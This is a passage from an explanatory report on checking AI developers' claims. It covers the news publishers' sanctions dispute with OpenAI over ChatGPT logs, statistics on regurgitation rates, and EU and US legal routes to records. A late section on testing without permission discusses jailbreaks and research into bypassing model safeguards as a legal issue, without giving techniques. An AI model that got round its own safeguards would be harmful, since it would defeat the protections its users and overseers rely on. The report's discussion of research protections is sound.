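On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. Much of their account comes from depositions (questioning under oath before trial) of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. The public copy of their filing blacks out most of his answers. The table separates what the judges have said from what only the publishers assert.

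| The publishers' account | Has the court confirmed it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions | Wang used this figure when she questioned OpenAI at a hearing on 15 January 2026 |
| The redactions made the data "unusable" | Wang said so at that hearing; the motion cites no written finding |
| OpenAI replaced about 10% of the sample | Allegation |
| OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 | The publishers' account of Monaco's testimony |
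| OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to keep them | Allegation; in February 2026 Wang called compliance with her order an "ongoing issue" |
| OpenAI falsely told the court that it couldn't search its logs | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed Monaco's first deposition | Yes; the court found that objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning |

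Wang put the redactions at over a thousand in each of 15.4 million logs. The total of 19 billion redactions works out at about 1,230 per log. According to OpenAI's brief in the authors' case, the 20 million conversations contain 95 million replies, or just under five each, which implies roughly 260 redactions for every question and answer. OpenAI explained that it had used an AI redaction tool with additional layers. It delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

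If the publishers have described the 78 million conversations correctly, the set weakens OpenAI's privacy objection. OpenAI had already removed personal details from those conversations when it was arguing that it couldn't safely release 20 million. However, removing details for the company's own staff may require less caution than removing them for an opponent in court. In May 2026 OpenAI said the set had been available to the publishers since April 2025, on the machine where they inspected training data. The publishers reply that OpenAI had either lost track of it there or hidden it.

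The dispute about searching is harder to judge from the public papers. In May 2025, Monaco declared that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of decompressed logs and would have to design one. The publishers say he later admitted that OpenAI had tools for searching tens of millions of conversations and had used them. Both statements could be narrowly true, because searching a prepared set of 78 million conversations is easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But if OpenAI had such tools, it should have told the judge, who was trying to work out what it could search.

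It would also have mattered to users, because keeping every conversation for a lawsuit means keeping chats they have chosen to delete. OpenAI fought this on privacy grounds. In January 2025, the publishers had asked OpenAI to preserve the logs that contained their articles. With a working search tool, OpenAI could have searched each month's conversations, saved the matches, recorded how many other conversations there were, and deleted those.

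In its August response to the motion, OpenAI argued that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the conduct in question routine for a heavily litigated case. A large and expensive production can still leave out important records, so the cost doesn't disprove the specific allegations about deletion and replacement.

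OpenAI's page on the lawsuit, with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the sanctions. It does record that the court granted OpenAI's motion over a study that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded without disclosing it. The plaintiffs withdrew the study. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the court had not yet decided the main motions either. PPC Land adds that the publishers are holding back their claims against OpenAI about copied outputs until the court rules on sanctions.

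Among other penalties, the plaintiffs have asked the court to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work, or would have contained it if OpenAI had produced them properly. If the court grants this, the finding will be a penalty for losing or hiding evidence, so nobody should later cite it as a measurement of how often ChatGPT copies articles.

### What 20 million conversations can show

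Suppose a search of 20 million randomly chosen conversations finds no copied text. The rule of 3/n then gives a 95% upper limit of 3 / 20,000,000 on the share of conversations that contain copied text, or 1,500 in every 10 billion.

In the news case, OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation from the publishers' works, a rate of 0.00012%. That scales up to 12,000 in every 10 billion conversations, with a 95% interval of about 7,700 to 17,900. In the authors' case, he or another OpenAI expert found 14 instances of verbatim or near-verbatim copying, which scales up to 7,000. The longest was 122 words, and 12 of the 14 were 32 words or fewer. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions in the news case were 29 and 43 words. Short fragments like these could result from a filter that interrupts a reply partway through a match, or from a model that has seldom memorized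 longer passages.

OpenAI reports that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News papers down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. These percentages don't all have the same denominator. The lowest rate would equal 0.4 of a conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have divided by a larger number. Even so, the publishers' experts had a reason to look for more copies, so their low counts are better evidence than OpenAI's own.

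All of these rates assume that the sample was random and that the search could recognise a copy. The publishers' allegations challenge both assumptions.

In their motion, the publishers say OpenAI replaced over a million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Elsewhere in the motion, they give the total as over two million. Replacing deleted conversations wouldn't bias the sample if the deletions had nothing to do with content, but people may be more likely to delete a chat, or use a temporary one, when they are doing something like getting round a paywall.

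If the missing conversations make up a tenth of all those on ChatGPT, and one in 10,000 of them contains copied text, then ten billion conversations would include 100,000 copies that are not reflected in the sample. The limit of 1,500 applies only to the kinds of conversation that remained.

The 24 real hits give a basis for estimating how much bias would matter. If conversations in the missing tenth were ten times as likely as the rest to contain a copy, the total per 10 billion would be 22,800, with 10,800 from the remaining nine-tenths and 12,000 from the missing tenth. That is nearly double the reported figure, but still about one conversation in 440,000. For copying to reach one conversation in 10,000, the missing tenth would need a rate more than 800 times as high as the rest. It is therefore unlikely that large-scale regurgitation was missed because of the replacements alone.

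Logs that weren't available for sampling may leave a bigger gap. The sample couldn't include conversations that OpenAI had deleted before sampling began, and the public motion blacks out their share of the total. The publishers also allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and said it didn't control business customers' logs. The measured rate applies to the consumer conversations that OpenAI still had, and no statistical correction can extend it to the others.

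**Redacted text.** A search for copied text usually looks for a run of consecutive words, and one redaction breaks the run. If a tool removes words at random, the chance that a run of 16 words survives intact falls quickly:

| Share of words removed | Chance that a 16-word run survives | Upper limit per 10 billion after finding no copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 20 | 44% | About 3,400 |
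| 1 in 10 | 19% | About 8,100 |
| 1 in 5 | 2.8% | About 53,000 |

The last column divides 1,500 by the chance of survival. If the redactions hide every copy, there is no upper limit. Real redactions aren't random, which probably makes things worse for the publishers, because a privacy tool removes names and places and news articles contain many of both. The version delivered in January 2026 still hid some of the publishers' names and web domains, according to their motion. Someone searching for an article's text might still find it, but a search for replies that mention nytimes.com could find none, however many there were.

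The parties could have measured this loss instead of arguing about it. They could have invented a few thousand conversations, inserted passages from the publishers' articles into some of them, and run the same redaction tool and then the search over the whole set. The share of inserted passages that the search found would have given the correction without exposing any user.

### What the earlier logs add

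Published figures suggest that regurgitation was no more common in the logs from before OpenAI's filter than in the later ones. It should have been more common if the filter had been hiding a lot of it. The parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations of news articles in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land. That total appears to be the 20 million sample plus the 88 million earlier logs. Even if all 68 came from the earlier logs, the rate there would be 0.77 per million, compared with 1.2 per million in the later sample. For books, the rate is at most 0.35 per million in the earlier logs, if all 31 instances came from them, and 0.7 per million in the later sample.

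This is fairly good evidence that ordinary users rarely received long copies even without the filter. It doesn't show that the filter is useless, because the comparison has several weaknesses. The experts may have used different definitions of a copy. The earlier models already had some training to refuse requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI also described the earlier sets as unrepresentative when it was trying to avoid producing them.

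Unlike the earlier sets, the later sample also includes conversations in which ChatGPT opened web pages to answer a question. A chatbot can copy from a page it has just read without having memorised anything, so some of the later hits may not involve the model's training. The publishers allege that OpenAI's replacements reduced the number of these browsing conversations. If so, the bias mainly affects their claims about copying from live web pages. Whether ChatGPT memorised the text or fetched it could matter to the outcome. In a brief that Rijo describes, the Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in its answers probably isn't.

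OpenAI's count for the 20 million conversations comes close to "reproduced" on the four-step grade, because its opponents searched the same logs and also found very few copies. The broader claim that regurgitation is rare across ChatGPT is graded "seen by outsiders on the developer's terms". A judge set some of those terms, but OpenAI deleted, replaced and redacted the records before anyone else saw them.

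### Five million records from Anthropic

In August 2025, a California court ordered a similar but smaller release in a lawsuit that Concord Music Group and other music publishers are pursuing against Anthropic. The court directed Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. Both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to do so. OpenAI replies that another company's choice sets no precedent and doesn't justify exposing OpenAI's users. OpenAI is right that Anthropic couldn't waive the privacy of ChatGPT's users, but the example makes it harder to argue that producing millions of conversations is unworkable.

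The part of the California ruling that Wang quotes is about a different kind of privacy. The music publishers said they needed privacy while they reviewed the records, presumably so that Anthropic couldn't watch what they searched for. The court found this concern persuasive and decided that a compromise proposed by Anthropic largely dealt with it. By contrast, the publishers in the OpenAI case had to inspect training data on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

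OpenAI had itself relied on an earlier ruling in the Anthropic case, from May 2025, in which the judge used Cochran's formula to decide how many records to sample. The formula gives the sample needed to estimate a share to within a chosen margin:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected share, e is the margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a share near 50% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 9,604. A sample that size is large enough to estimate how many conversations are about music, but if 1.2 conversations per million contain copied text, it has a 99% chance of containing none. Estimating such a low rate requires a margin that is a fraction of the rate itself, and therefore a sample of millions of conversations.

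Five million records would be enough to detect a rate like the one in ChatGPT's logs. A search would be expected to find six copies, with only about a 0.25% chance of finding none. If it did find none, the upper limit on the rate would be 6,000 per 10 billion, four times as high as with 20 million records. Like The Intercept, a single small music publisher could easily find nothing in a sample of either size.

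The two cases would also need different definitions of a significant copy. A passage of 32 words is a trivial part of a novel, but it can be an entire verse of a song. A developer that reports only copies longer than 50 words would miss most of the copying that matters to a songwriter, so developers should state the shortest match they count when they publish a regurgitation rate.

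## Using legal rights to demand records

The news publishers could demand OpenAI's logs because they were suing the company. People without a lawsuit need a law that gives them or a regulator a right to the records. Two European laws now do this. California requires the largest developers to publish documents about their risks but gives outsiders no right to the underlying records.

| Legal route | Who may ask | For which records | Confidentiality limits | Position in December 2026 |
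|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Technical documents, other information needed to check compliance, the model itself | Officials must protect trade secrets | In force since August; requests need not be public |
| EU Digital Services Act, non-public data | Vetted researchers, through a regulator | Data for studying systemic risks in the EU | The regulator sets privacy and security conditions for each request | Covers ChatGPT from January 2027 |
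| EU Digital Services Act, public data | Researchers with no commercial interest | Whatever anyone can see in the service | Researchers must protect personal data | Covers ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; developers must publish | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Developers may redact trade secrets and security details | In force since January |
| US federal bills | Government evaluators, in one draft | Access from inside the company | Not settled | Not law |

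### The AI Act and its code of practice

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also run tests to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

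Unlike in many voluntary reviews, the developer can't choose the questions or veto the findings. But officials have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn little beyond their conclusions. Researchers and journalists can't use either article. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, and it doesn't have to announce its requests, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it has made none.

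A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no qualified evaluator. They also agree that, after release, they will give an "adequate" number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

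This is much more than a customer gets. The Code also addresses one of Bucknall and colleagues' main worries by forbidding signatories to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. But the developer still selects the evaluators using its own criteria, and the Code doesn't specify how many are adequate. Because the Code concerns access to models, it does little to help evaluators check claims about users.

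### A chatbot under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so in December 2026 nobody could yet use these duties to get records from ChatGPT. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists no later designation as of 18 October. The duties also cover AI features inside services that were already designated, such as the AI Overviews in Google's search results.

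Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two rights to data. Under paragraph 12, researchers with or without a university post can get data that is publicly accessible in the service. They will probably get little from ChatGPT this way, because most conversations are visible only to the user. Under paragraph 4, vetted researchers can request non-public data. To be vetted, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding.

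Suppose a psychologist wants to check OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Serious harm to mental well-being is one of the systemic risks that the law names, so her project should qualify. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out how a request works:

1. She applies through an online portal, describing the data she needs and how she will protect it.
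2. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides within 80 working days, unless it gives reasons for taking longer. OpenAI's European company is Irish, so this would be Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a request that sets the conditions. It could require her to read conversations in a secure environment and take no copies.
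4. OpenAI can ask for changes, for example because the data doesn't exist. Commercial interests don't automatically justify refusal, but they can justify tighter security.
5. She publishes her results free of charge.

The fourth step is the most valuable for anyone told that a record is a trade secret, because the question becomes how to release the record rather than whether to release it. But the psychologist's project has to concern risks in the EU, and she would probably receive only European users' data, which can't confirm a worldwide percentage. The route also works poorly for claims about benchmark scores, since most of these claims have no clear link to a systemic risk.

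The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT either. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations never involve a web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If OpenAI disputes this, the psychologist could be limited to conversations that involved a search and miss many of the ones she needs. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but this doesn't show how OpenAI will respond to a request for chats.

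OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads. It started showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" about the conversations in which they want their ads to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that publishing the hints for each ad would show whether a company can ask to appear beside someone describing their symptoms. She thinks OpenAI may argue that the law doesn't require this. If OpenAI publishes the hints, outsiders could check some claims about advertising without seeing any user's conversation.

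### How researchers have fared so far

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since late October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for data from social media platforms, though some concerned AI features. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported that regulators had not approved any applications, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

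AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated systems, made one of the first requests. It asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access, but if no one had been approved by mid-September, it had probably only applied.

Another team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. The team reports in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that the Irish regulator rejected the application almost four months later because it failed five of seven criteria. Two team members had earlier taken part in a pilot that discussed the procedure in detail, so a newcomer might find the process even harder. An application about ChatGPT filed in the first week of January 2027 could wait until late April for a decision, and OpenAI could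 then ask for changes.

### What US law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model above the threshold, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

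SB 53 doesn't entitle outsiders to raw outputs, item-level results or logs, and it doesn't require anyone to audit the summaries. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That leaves out most of the claims readers want to check, such as those about regurgitation, biased lending decisions and distressed users.

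SB 53 improves on ordinary redaction by requiring a company that removes trade secrets or security details from a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The company must also keep the full version for five years. METR's redaction statements serve a similar purpose, but under SB 53 the company writes the description itself. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. For now, regulators may be most likely to learn from those employees that a summary doesn't match the records.

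Three federal proposals would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

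Evaluators based inside a company could follow a question from one record to the next, as the reviewers at OpenAI did when they noticed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. They also wouldn't need the company to invite them back. But the public would benefit much less if the evaluators could report only to the government. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

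### Testing without permission

An outsider with no right to the records can still test the product, but doing so may break the company's rules. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included bypassing a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research into how easily those safeguards fail. Checking a claim that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests requires roughly this kind of research.

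Other terms restrict less obvious kinds of work:

- OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security purposes. Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a way of asking for it.
- OpenAI also bars users from classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which much social science does.
- Anthropic bars systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
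- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing a chatbot off as a human, which some psychology experiments require.

Under Anthropic's rule on emotions, much depends on the company's consent. In Anthropic's own pilot, Claude labelled users' moods for the Oxford team. A team that used Claude to label moods in donated conversations without Anthropic's involvement would have to rely on the safety exception, which might not cover the work.

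Davidson and colleagues compared the wording of the terms, not how companies enforce them, and they didn't interview researchers who had run into trouble. The terms may have changed since. But vague terms can discourage researchers even if a company never acts on them, because a university's lawyers have to decide in advance whether a project is allowed. Platforms do sometimes act. AlgorithmWatch reports that X blocked its research into AI-generated sexual images.

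Copyright law adds a risk in the United States. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act bans bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company could argue that this covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful outputs. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from terms of service and account bans rather than from section 1201. That reasoning suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that most such tests are lawful. The exemption for good-faith security research may not help either, since a biased answer isn't clearly a security flaw. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

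*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. The promise on accounts matters because losing access can end a study more quickly than a lawsuit would. Independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers. Davidson and colleagues similarly propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms that would allow genuine research with ethical oversight.

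The EU's Code of Practice already contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing users' confidential data. They also agree not to delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. The safe harbour appears to protect only evaluators a company has accepted, so a researcher with an ordinary account would still depend on the terms of service.

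### Three ways for a disclosure rule to fail

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that rules requiring developers to disclose their training data fail because of three gaps. One is the specification gap, the difference between the information a rule requires and the information needed to meet its goal. For example, California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted work. But a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs at least a yes or no.

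The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone checks. Nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, so a false statement about consent could go uncorrected for years. The impact gap is that even accurate disclosures may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

Article 40 is a hard test for this argument because it was written to give researchers more than a summary, and it covers many records besides training data.

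The DSA still has a specification gap, because neither it nor its detailed rules define "data" (Annabell, 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*). Annabell argues that platforms use this to narrow the word to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. If OpenAI did the same, the psychologist would get only a more detailed version of the percentages she wanted to check. The official guidance supports her request. Researchers can ask for data that isn't in a company's published catalogue, and secure environments would serve little purpose if every dataset were anonymous. The gap is therefore narrower than with AB 2013, and the Irish regulator could close most of it by approving one request for conversations.

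The enforcement gap is wider. Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access* describes how the Commission fined X €40 million for breaching paragraph 12, which covers public data. But the Commission issued its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it gave X six more months to carry out its compliance plan. Researchers will therefore have waited about two and a half years. So far, no company has had to respond to a request for non-public data, because regulators hadn't approved one. Even after approval, a researcher would find it hard to tell whether the company had supplied everything. The reviewers at OpenAI could tell only because they had a second record to compare with the transcripts.

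Nobody can measure the impact gap until a vetted researcher gets data and publishes a result. Article 40 has one advantage over a published summary, which works only if readers act on it, because the Commission can use researchers' findings in its own investigations. As Peers explains, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.
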